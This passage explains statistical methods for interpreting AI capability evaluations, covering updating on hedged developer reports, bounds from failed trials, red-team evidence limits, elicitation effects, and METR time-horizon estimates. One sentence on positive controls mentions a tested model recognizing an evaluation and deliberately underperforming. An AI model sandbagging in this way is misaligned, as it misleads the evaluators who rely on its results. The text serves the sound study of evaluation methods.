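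A reader who has some idea of how developers behave can assign a probability to each value of *q*. Her answer is then the average of the answers for each *q*, weighted by the probability of that *q* given the report.

For example, she might think it equally likely that the developer is reluctant to hedge (*q* = 0.1) or quick to hedge (*q* = 0.9). After seeing the hedge, she would give High a probability of 0.87 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The reluctant developer publishes the hedge for 23% of its models and the quick one for 47%. Weighting the two probabilities by these rates gives 0.57, the same as using the average value of *q*, 0.5. A simple average would give 0.65, which is too high because a developer that hedges readily was more likely to produce the hedge. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, describe the same procedure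 for two candidate mechanisms, which is to mix them in proportion to their probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to the mixture.

When the same developer issues a second report, her update depends on the spread of her beliefs about *q* as well as their average. The first hedge raises her expected value of *q* from 0.5 to about 0.64, because it suggests that this developer hedges readily. If the developer gives the same hedge for its next model, and the priors are the same, her probability of High is 0.51 instead of 0.57. A reader who had been certain that *q* was 0.5 would have stayed at 0.57.

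This rule makes the best use of evidence about the developer, but it gives little protection against a bad choice of prior. Dominiak and colleagues prove that every updating rule in a very wide class agrees with Bayes' rule under some reporting mechanism. The class includes any rule under which, when a reader learns that a set of states contains the truth, no state in the set loses probability and every state outside it does. Calling an answer Bayesian therefore guarantees very little if its author was free to choose the mechanism. In the three-level example, a suitable prior over *q* can justify any probability of High from 0.40 to 1. Anyone who publishes a single figure should also publish the *q* behind it, so that readers can substitute their own.

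### Judgements that exclude nothing

An evaluator inside the company may have evidence that doesn't rule out any level. For example, she might watch the model's attempts at a difficult task and raise her probability of High from 0.2 to 0.6. She would still have to divide the remaining 0.4 between Low and Moderate.

Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, keeps the old proportions within each category. Low and Moderate began at 0.5 and 0.3, a ratio of 5 to 3, so they become 0.25 and 0.15. In general, if the evidence gives new probabilities α₁, …, αₙ to categories *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ that don't overlap and together cover every state, the new probability of any claim *V* is:

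P′(*V*) = α₁P(*V* | *U*₁) + … + αₙP(*V* | *U*ₙ)

Ordinary conditioning is the case where one α is 1. In the example, Low keeps a probability of 0.25 because the evaluator's judgement, unlike the published hedge, doesn't exclude it.

Grünwald and Halpern work out when this gives the correct answer. First, her judgement must be accurate, meaning that 60% of the models to which she would give 0.6 really are High. Second, she must be equally likely to reach this judgement about a Low model and a Moderate one. The second condition is doubtful here, because a Moderate model is more likely to come close to success and leave her unsure. If she would reach the judgement four times as often about Moderate models as about Low ones, the remaining 0.4 should split into about 0.12 for Low and 0.28 for Moderate. The probability of High is 0.6 either way, so this error does no harm if only that probability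 matters.

Jeffrey conditioning takes the 0.6 as given, and an outside reader shouldn't simply copy it. By moving from 20% to 60%, the evaluator treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 6, as in the earlier network-intrusion example. A reader with a lower prior who copied the 60% would also adopt the evaluator's prior. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing the likelihood ratio along with her conclusion.

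### Making the smallest change

Jeffrey conditioning needs categories that don't overlap. Minimum relative entropy accepts a wider range of statements. It treats a statement as a constraint and chooses, from all the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the one closest to the prior. The measure of distance is relative entropy:

Σ P′(*x*) log₂(P′(*x*) / P(*x*))

If the constraint is that High has a probability of 0.6, Jeffrey conditioning gives the distribution closest to the prior. It is 0.55 bits from the prior, compared with 0.57 bits if the remaining 0.4 were split equally between Low and Moderate. Minimum relative entropy and Jeffrey conditioning always agree when a statement gives probabilities to non-overlapping categories that cover every state. If the constraint is that Low is impossible, minimum relative entropy reduces to naive conditioning, so the hedge gives High a probability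 of 0.40.

When the categories overlap, minimum relative entropy can disagree with Bayes' rule applied to the full reporting process. Grünwald and Halpern study a simple case with two overlapping categories and two possible reports, each of which gives a probability for each category. The two methods disagree on both reports unless Jeffrey conditioning could have handled each of them. A report with probabilities picked at random has zero probability of being one that Jeffrey conditioning could handle.

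Updating by minimum relative entropy can produce posteriors that don't average to the prior. In an invented example, a model has a dangerous cyber capability with probability 0.4 and, independently, a dangerous biological capability with probability 0.3, so the probability of both is 0.12. An evaluator issues one of two reports, equally often. One gives probabilities of 0.6 for cyber and 0.5 for biology, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.1. These average to the priors, as they should. Minimum relative entropy keeps the capabilities independent after each report, so the probability of both is 0.30 after the first and 0.02 after the second. Those average 0.16, but correct posteriors would average 0.12. High figures for the two capabilities tend to arrive together, and the method doesn't account for this.

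A similar fault appears in a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a region with four equally likely quarters, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular Red quarter. This doesn't seem to bear on whether she is in Blue or Red territory. Yet updating by minimum relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 0.50 to about 0.53, and Grünwald and Halpern note that it raises this probability whatever odds headquarters gives, unless they are even. Judy could therefore predict the increase before hearing the message.

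According to Grünwald and Halpern, minimum relative entropy does come close to the correct answer in one common situation, when the report is an average over many independent results. A mean score over hundreds of similar, independent runs might qualify, but a statement about a threshold doesn't.

### Statements from a source the reader cannot model

Sometimes a reader can't list the statements that might have appeared, so she can't average over possible reporting mechanisms or guard against the worst one. Dominiak and colleagues give the example of a clinical AI system that tells a doctor that 80% of similar patients improved. The doctor can understand this statement with no idea how likely the system was to produce it.

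Inertial updating is a proposed method for cases where the reporting mechanism is unknown. The reader treats the statement as a set of acceptable probability distributions. If her prior is already in the set, she keeps it. Otherwise she moves to the distribution in the set that is nearest to her prior. She can choose how to measure distance, and minimizing relative entropy is a special case.

The result for the hedge depends heavily on how she translates it. If "cannot be ruled out" means that High has a probability of at least 5%, her prior of 0.20 already satisfies it and she changes nothing. If it means that Low is impossible, she gets the naive answer of 0.40 with any of a large family of distances that Dominiak and colleagues call Bayesian. With ordinary Euclidean distance, she would split Low's 0.5 equally between the other two levels and reach 0.45.

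Even the Bayesian distances can give different posteriors for other statements, so two readers can start with the same prior, trust the same statement and still disagree. For the statement "High is at least as likely as Moderate", relative entropy in the form above raises the probability of Low slightly, from 0.500 to 0.505. Reversing the roles of prior and posterior in the formula gives another Bayesian distance, which leaves Low at 0.500 and puts High and Moderate at 0.25 each. That version also leaves Judy Benjamin's probability for Blue at one half.

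If the reader only partly trusts the source, Dominiak and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the prior and the new distribution. If she weights them equally, she would go from 0.20 to 0.30 on the hedge, under the translation that excludes Low. Low would keep a probability of 0.25, which makes sense only if she suspects the developer's statement could be false.

The larger drawback is that inertial updating uses only the content of a statement and leaves out what the reader could learn from the developer's decision to use those words. That is reasonable if she knows nothing about the decision, but it loses useful information if she knows that the developer hates to hedge. Inertial updating can reproduce Bayes' rule for a known mechanism, but only if she first builds the mechanism's probabilities into the constraint.

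Grünwald and Halpern raise the even simpler option of ignoring the report. They claim that in many situations this does better than naive conditioning, Jeffrey conditioning or minimum relative entropy. For the prisoner who asked the jailer for a name, it gives the right answer if the jailer is equally likely to give either name when he has a choice. It fails for the hedge, because it leaves the probability of High at 0.20, which is below every value possible with a truthful developer, whatever *q* is.

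### Choosing a rule

The table compares the rules on the three-level example. All the figures come from the published hedge except the one for Jeffrey conditioning, which needs a judgement like the evaluator's.

| Rule | P(High) | What the reader assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative updating | 0.40 to 1 | The developer is truthful and always publishes one of the two statements |
| Worst-case-optimal updating | 0.70 | The same, plus a suitable penalty for errors, such as the logarithmic one |
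| Prior over *q* with a mean of 0.5 | 0.57 | She can say how probable each reporting habit is |
| Jeffrey conditioning | 0.60 | The judgement about High is accurate and doesn't bear on Low versus Moderate |
| Minimum relative entropy | 0.40 | The choice of statement carries no information beyond its content |
| Inertial updating | 0.20 or 0.40 | She trusts the content, can translate it into a constraint and has a measure of distance |

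Regulators have the most reason to use conservative updating, because they must justify their decisions to companies that would dispute any particular value of *q*, and the range of probabilities doesn't depend on that value. If safeguards are justified even when the probability of High is 0.40, regulators can require them without settling the value of *q*. They can also change the reporting mechanism. If they require developers to publish one of the two statements for every model, the lower limit on the probability of High after a hedge rises from 0 to 0.40. If they require bands that don't overlap, *q* is no longer needed.

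A forecaster usually has to submit one number that will later be scored. If she has evidence about the developer's habits, she can use it by setting a prior over *q*. If she has none and the scoring rule is logarithmic or Brier, the worst-case-optimal answer limits her expected loss. She should be wary of that answer when High was very improbable to begin with, because it ignores that low initial probability.

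An evaluator who has seen the runs doesn't need to guess how someone chose the wording. If she can estimate how probable her results would be at each level, she should use Bayes' rule directly. If she can judge only the overall probability of High and has no reason to think her evidence separates Low from Moderate, she should use Jeffrey conditioning. Inertial updating is a fallback for an outside reader who reads a sentence she could not have anticipated, from a source she knows nothing about.

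## What failed attempts say about a missing capability

When every run fails, the results are hard to interpret, even for an evaluator who has seen the runs. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, but one that fails ten times may lack the skill, have been unlucky, or have needed a tool that the evaluator didn't provide. Repeating the test makes bad luck a less likely explanation but doesn't supply a missing tool, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect of the setup separately.

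### Bounds from zero successes

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
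|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation. To exclude a rate ten times smaller, an evaluator needs about ten times as many trials.

The bound for ten trials means that a model with a success rate of 26% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of failing every time. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% probability of being below 26%. A probability for *p* itself requires a prior, and the figure depends on which prior the evaluator uses. If she initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, she can be 95% sure after ten failures that *p* is below 24%.

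A low success rate can still matter if attempts are easy to repeat. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, shows how to report a test that finds nothing. A check of 20 components found no false signals. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.91% on the method's false-positive rate rather than claiming it is zero. The check passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. The limit does not apply to kinds of component outside the sample.

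### Testing whether a capability is absent

Policies often state or imply an unacceptable success rate, and the evaluator has to find out whether her results rule it out. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether *k* successes in *n* trials are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, an exact test requires 29 trials with no successes, or 46 with one. Twenty trials with no successes are too few, because a model with a 10% success rate would produce that result 12% of the time.

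A good test also needs power, the probability of clearing a model whose success rate really is low. A model with a 2% success rate is well under the threshold, but it has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 trials, which would prevent it from being cleared. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims. The models may well have lacked those capabilities, but there were too few trials to establish it.

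Testing several capabilities gives an evaluator more chances to rule one out wrongly. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections in the paper, divides the permitted error risk equally among the capabilities. With five capabilities, the permitted risk for each falls from 5% to 1%, and the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a success rate of 10% or more rises from 29 to 44.

Evaluators can save trials by checking results as they arrive, but they need a stopping rule designed for this. Suppose an evaluator plans 29 trials, sees one success and extends the test to 46 trials. She now has two chances to clear the model, and the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a 10% success rate rises to about 7%.

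The sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between an unacceptable success rate and an acceptable one, and stops when it crosses either of two preset limits. If the rates are 10% and 2%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, while each success multiplies it by 5. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, 35 consecutive failures are enough to settle on the lower rate, and each success adds about 19 to the number of failures required. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues recommend sequential testing for model evaluation in general, because fixed-size benchmarks waste computation or give unreliable answers when their size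 doesn't match the question.

### The limits of a clean red-team result

For rare harms, the number of trials can exceed any realistic budget. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates where this happens for red teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. If *n* prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio for the elevated rate is:

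[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The evaluator chooses a target τ for this ratio. A τ of 0.5, for example, means that a clean result must at least halve the odds of the elevated rate. If she can afford at most *N* prompts, the lowest rate at which a clean result can reach the target is roughly:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*))

Above this boundary, a benchmark within the budget is large enough. Below it, no benchmark within the budget can provide that much evidence of safety, however varied its prompts. With a budget of 100,000 prompts and both *r* and τ at 0.5, the boundary is about one harmful output in 72,000. Kaur gives these numbers of clean prompts for *r* = 0.5:

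| Elevated harm rate | Prompts needed to halve its odds | Prompts needed to cut its odds to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The choice of τ depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the prior odds. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a τ of 1/100.

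The theorem assumes that the trials are approximately independent, share one harm rate and are scored by a fixed rule. A stricter judge who flags borderline answers would raise the measured rate and could lift a type of harm back above the boundary. Evaluators would need only about half as many prompts if the acceptable rate were zero instead of half of *p*. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because the underlying rates are largely unmeasured.

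According to the paper, a clean result can carry more evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much, but both results favour the acceptable rate. We would expect about five harmful outputs at the elevated rate and about 2.6 at the acceptable rate, so one is fewer than expected at either rate. A single harmful output does prove that the model can produce it, which is often what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know.

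The same formula applies to experts who adapt their attacks as they go, if we replace *p* and *rp* with the probabilities that a whole campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and a safe one. If those are 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Readers therefore need the success rate against safe models as well as dangerous ones, and some evaluators publish only the latter. Evaluators can also exaggerate their evidence by counting every prompt in a campaign as a trial, when 100 prompts that an expert adapts to each previous answer make up only one trial.

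### Elicitation as part of the likelihood

How far a failure counts against a capability depends on how often a capable model would have succeeded in the same test. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a model has some capability. Her test produces a success with probability 0.6 if the model is capable and 0.05 if it isn't, perhaps through a lucky guess. After a failure, the probability that the model is capable is:

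(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 0.15

Now suppose poor prompts or missing tools reduce a capable model's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, while the chance of a lucky guess stays the same.

| Chance that a capable model succeeds | P(capable) after success | P(capable) after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

With weak elicitation, a failure hardly changes the prior of 0.3, but a success still doubles it. An outside reader who sees only "the model failed" can't tell whether to lower the estimate to 0.15 or 0.27.

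Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is optimal. This is a good reason not to treat a failure as a permanent limit, since later tools or training may bring out more. But a failure can be informative without optimal elicitation if the evaluator knows roughly how often a capable model would succeed. They also accept that, for misuse, evaluators need only consider what human attackers could elicit. Evaluators who are better at elicitation than the attackers could in principle rule out a misuse risk, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard.

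Evaluators can estimate how often a procedure detects a capability that is present by running a positive control, in which they apply the same procedure to a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the reference model resembles the one under test. If the tested model recognizes an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, the control will overstate how strongly its failure indicates that it lacks the capability.

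When eliciting a capability, evaluators can directly vary how many tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, the model may use before they stop it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these budgets for models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely and the sample was only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. A failure at the usual budget is therefore much weaker evidence of inability on FrontierMath than on SWE-Bench Pro. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

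On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 when they didn't. The more relevant condition depends on the threat. An intruder usually finds out whether an attack has worked, while someone asking for a laboratory protocol may not.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a flat curve may reflect the test procedure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of them work, wants an argument from inability to include evidence that evaluators took precautions against under-elicitation. AISI adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as a model's results approach a threshold.

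### Missing a threshold crossing

In practice, evaluators follow a succession of models and want to know when one crosses a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, made an early attempt to calculate how late they might be. Their model places dangers on a single scale and takes the highest level that evaluators detect as their estimate. A function *r*(*u*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level *u*. If the threshold is *y\** and the true level has reached *y*, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is:

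exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y\** to *y*

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the probability that evaluators still haven't detected the crossing when the true level reaches 10 is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, because evaluators have no good tests for more severe dangers, that probability rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. More tests below the threshold wouldn't help, since they can't detect that a model has passed it.

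Bova and colleagues assume in this model that every test aimed above the true level fails. This rules out false alarms, so the estimate is never too high, but it falls further behind the true level wherever sensitivity drops. They chose their numbers for illustration and acknowledge that measuring sensitivity accurately will usually be difficult.

### What pass/fail scoring discards

AISI built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

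On a pass/fail scale, every model before Mythos Preview scored zero. Ten failures each give Opus 4.6 and the much older GPT-4o the same upper bound of 26% on their success rates, even though Opus 4.6 typically got through half the attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, also found steady gains as token budgets grew, with no plateau. Someone who saw only the final outcomes would have seen no sign of progress until a model first completed the attack.

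Partial progress can even reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier test, the prior was 0.3 and a failure lowered the probability of capability to 0.15. Suppose that capable models get past the halfway point in 80% of their failed runs, and incapable models in 10% of theirs. A failure beyond halfway then raises the probability to 0.59, almost twice the prior, while an earlier failure lowers it to 0.04. The pass/fail figure of 0.15 is the weighted average of these two. It is accurate for someone who knows only that the model failed, but it doesn't distinguish near misses from earlier failures.

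The number of steps a model completes should be interpreted carefully, because the steps aren't equally difficult and a model can get stuck before it reaches the ones that test the skill of interest. Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI concluded that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both ranges.

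Successes on the ranges are also limited evidence, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

### Dependent trials and unfamiliar conditions

The bound from zero successes assumes independent attempts, but repeated runs often share a setup. Suppose each setup of the weak test above has a two-thirds chance of lacking a tool that the task requires. Without the tool, even a capable model always fails. With it, a capable model succeeds with probability 0.6, so its average chance on a single run is still 0.2. Five failures would lower the probability of capability from 0.3 to 0.15 if each run had an independently built setup, but only to 0.27 if all five shared one, which is no lower than after a single failure.

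Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If a benchmark contains 25 variants of each question, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates that the benchmark provides only as much information as about 29% as many independent prompts. Getting no harmful responses to 299 prompts would then rule out a harm rate of roughly 3%, rather than 1%. Because this correction is approximate, Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is important.

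For tasks with several stages, the answer also depends on how much progress an agent loses when an attempt fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-analyse a published test in which models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, starting each time from a prepared position. They ask how many attempts, each at a single milestone, an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

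If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a formula supports a limit of 169 attempts based on the record, and a computer-assisted proof supports 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10. The 40 failures don't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 0.006%. But an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and the probability of getting them within 11 attempts is over 1%.

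These limits hold only if the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose a hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed in one campaign out of 11, and every attempt fails in the rest. Tests from fresh starts would show a success rate of about 9% at each milestone. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 0.8%, but the true chance of passing both is 9%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be checked by the test. An agent may reach a milestone in a different state from the one evaluators prepared, or find a route to the goal that bypasses the milestones.

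A larger sample doesn't help if the test prompts differ from those the model will receive in use. A model could pass every test and still fail often on a kind of request that the benchmark rarely includes. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts in each set resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and an attacker's prompts might be much closer to the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

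## Results beyond a test's range and runs whose score is disputed

Evaluators have the opposite problem when a model passes nearly every task. They can tell that its ability is above some level, but the test has too few hard tasks left for them to estimate how far above. METR's time horizon is a good case to study because METR publishes its code and data and several outsiders have re-analysed them.

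### How the time horizon works

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It uses estimates for the tasks without reliable times, which make up 29% of the suite according to Nguyen and Fithian in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

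METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives a formula equivalent to this one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Any other horizon can be calculated from *h* and β. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

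For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. This shallow curve predicts that the model passes 98% of one-minute tasks, 46% of 16-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

A model can consistently pass some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always passed about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information about a model than single runs of eight different tasks.

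### When a model passes the longest tasks

Estimating *h* requires some failures, because passes make a larger *h* more plausible and only failures make a smaller one more plausible. If a model passed every task, raising *h* would always improve the fit, so the data would set no upper limit on *h*.

Models near the top of the suite's range do fail some long tasks, but those tasks are few and the success curve is nearly flat there. With β at 0.6, a 46% success rate on 16-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 12 hours, and a 54% success rate to about 21 hours. In a group of five tasks, a single task changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

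To calculate its confidence intervals, METR draws new random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data, refits the curve to each sample and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizon estimates. Samples that happen to leave out most of the failures on long tasks produce very long horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

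METR changed the form of its report for Claude Mythos Preview, giving a horizon of "at least 16 hours" with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that it is known only to lie above or below some limit. The suite has a few longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit is METR's judgement about how far it can trust the suite.

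Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos Preview exceeded the suite's range only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success. He is right about the tasks, because the 80% crossing falls among shorter tasks, and the suite has more of those. But METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately from the 50% horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom independently, so improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra passes flatten the whole curve, which then drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

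The 80% figures have a further weakness. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses the runs with an item response model, which estimates the AI models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Its title describes METR's 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude off". The discrepancy arises because tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so the success rate on a typical one-hour task differs from the average over all one-hour tasks.

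### Updating on "at least 16 hours"

Suppose a reader expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of around 16 hours and gave a 68% probability to the range from 8 to 32 hours, about one doubling in each direction. Her prior for the base-2 logarithm of the horizon was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

The simplest update is to treat the 16-hour bound as certain, but this is too strong because METR's interval extends down to 8.5 hours. In that update, she removes all probability below 16 hours and rescales the rest, which moves her median to 25.5 hours.

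She can do better by accounting for the error in METR's estimate, since the bound applies to the estimate rather than the true value. An interval from 8.5 to 55 hours implies a standard error of about 0.69 doublings. If she knew only that an estimate with this error was 16 hours or more, her median for the true value would be 24.6 hours, and she would assign a 19% probability to values below 16 hours.

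But METR also published the interval. Its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is about 21.6 hours, so the data don't favour very long horizons. If she weights her prior and the measurement by their precision (one divided by the variance), the prior gets a weight of 1 and the measurement 2.1.

| How the reader treats the result | Median horizon | Probability that it is below 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
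| "At least 16" is certain | 25.5 hours | 0 |
| An imprecise estimate came out at 16 or more | 24.6 hours | 19% |
| The whole interval, as a measurement with error | 19.6 hours | 30% |

The last row assumes errors are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, which is doubtful at the edge of a suite. If the true error were twice as large, her median would be about 18 hours. Either way, the interval supports a much smaller update than the headline, so a reader who has both should use the interval.

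### Human attempts that failed

Censoring also affects the human times that METR measures models against. METR averages only successful attempts. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task would take them more than ten hours, and leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is.

For example, two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third stops after 10 hours without a solution. The geometric mean of the two successes is 4.9 hours. Counting the third person's time as 10 hours, the least it could be, raises the mean by 27% to 6.2 hours. The real figure is probably higher, since people tend to give up when they are far from a solution.

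In its March note, METR listed failed human attempts among what it had not yet modelled. A re-analysis from November 2026 counted them and found horizons 28 to 47% longer, with hardly any change in doubling times. This makes sense if every horizon grows by a similar percentage, because the trend line then moves up on a logarithmic chart and keeps its slope. The correction therefore matters for estimating how long a task a model can do now, but not for estimating how fast models are improving.

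Other errors can make a published horizon too long rather than too short. METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its contractors know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in an ordinary job. A reader therefore can't correct a published horizon just by adding 28 to 47%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures differently. Humans also succeed less often on longer tasks, so it fits a curve to their success rates and finds the task length up to which a model is more reliable than they are. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The two trends measure different things. The new measure also depends on where the model's and the humans' success curves cross, and because both curves are shallow, small errors in either can move that point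 a lot. This is a reason to put less weight on the 1.9-month figure.

### Other curves through the same runs

The estimated time horizon depends on the analysis, even when every score and human time stays the same. In its March note, METR reported a mistake in its own code, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices, and most of them also lowered these horizons.

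| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Score every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | Falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | For Opus 4.6, falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a differently shaped curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
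| Correct for noise in human times | 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

The first row looks paradoxical because better performance produces a lower score. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures means the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

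The result for private tasks raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on the public ones. Anthropic denied doing so, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result, since most of the difference came from five optimisation problems that the model is unusually good at.

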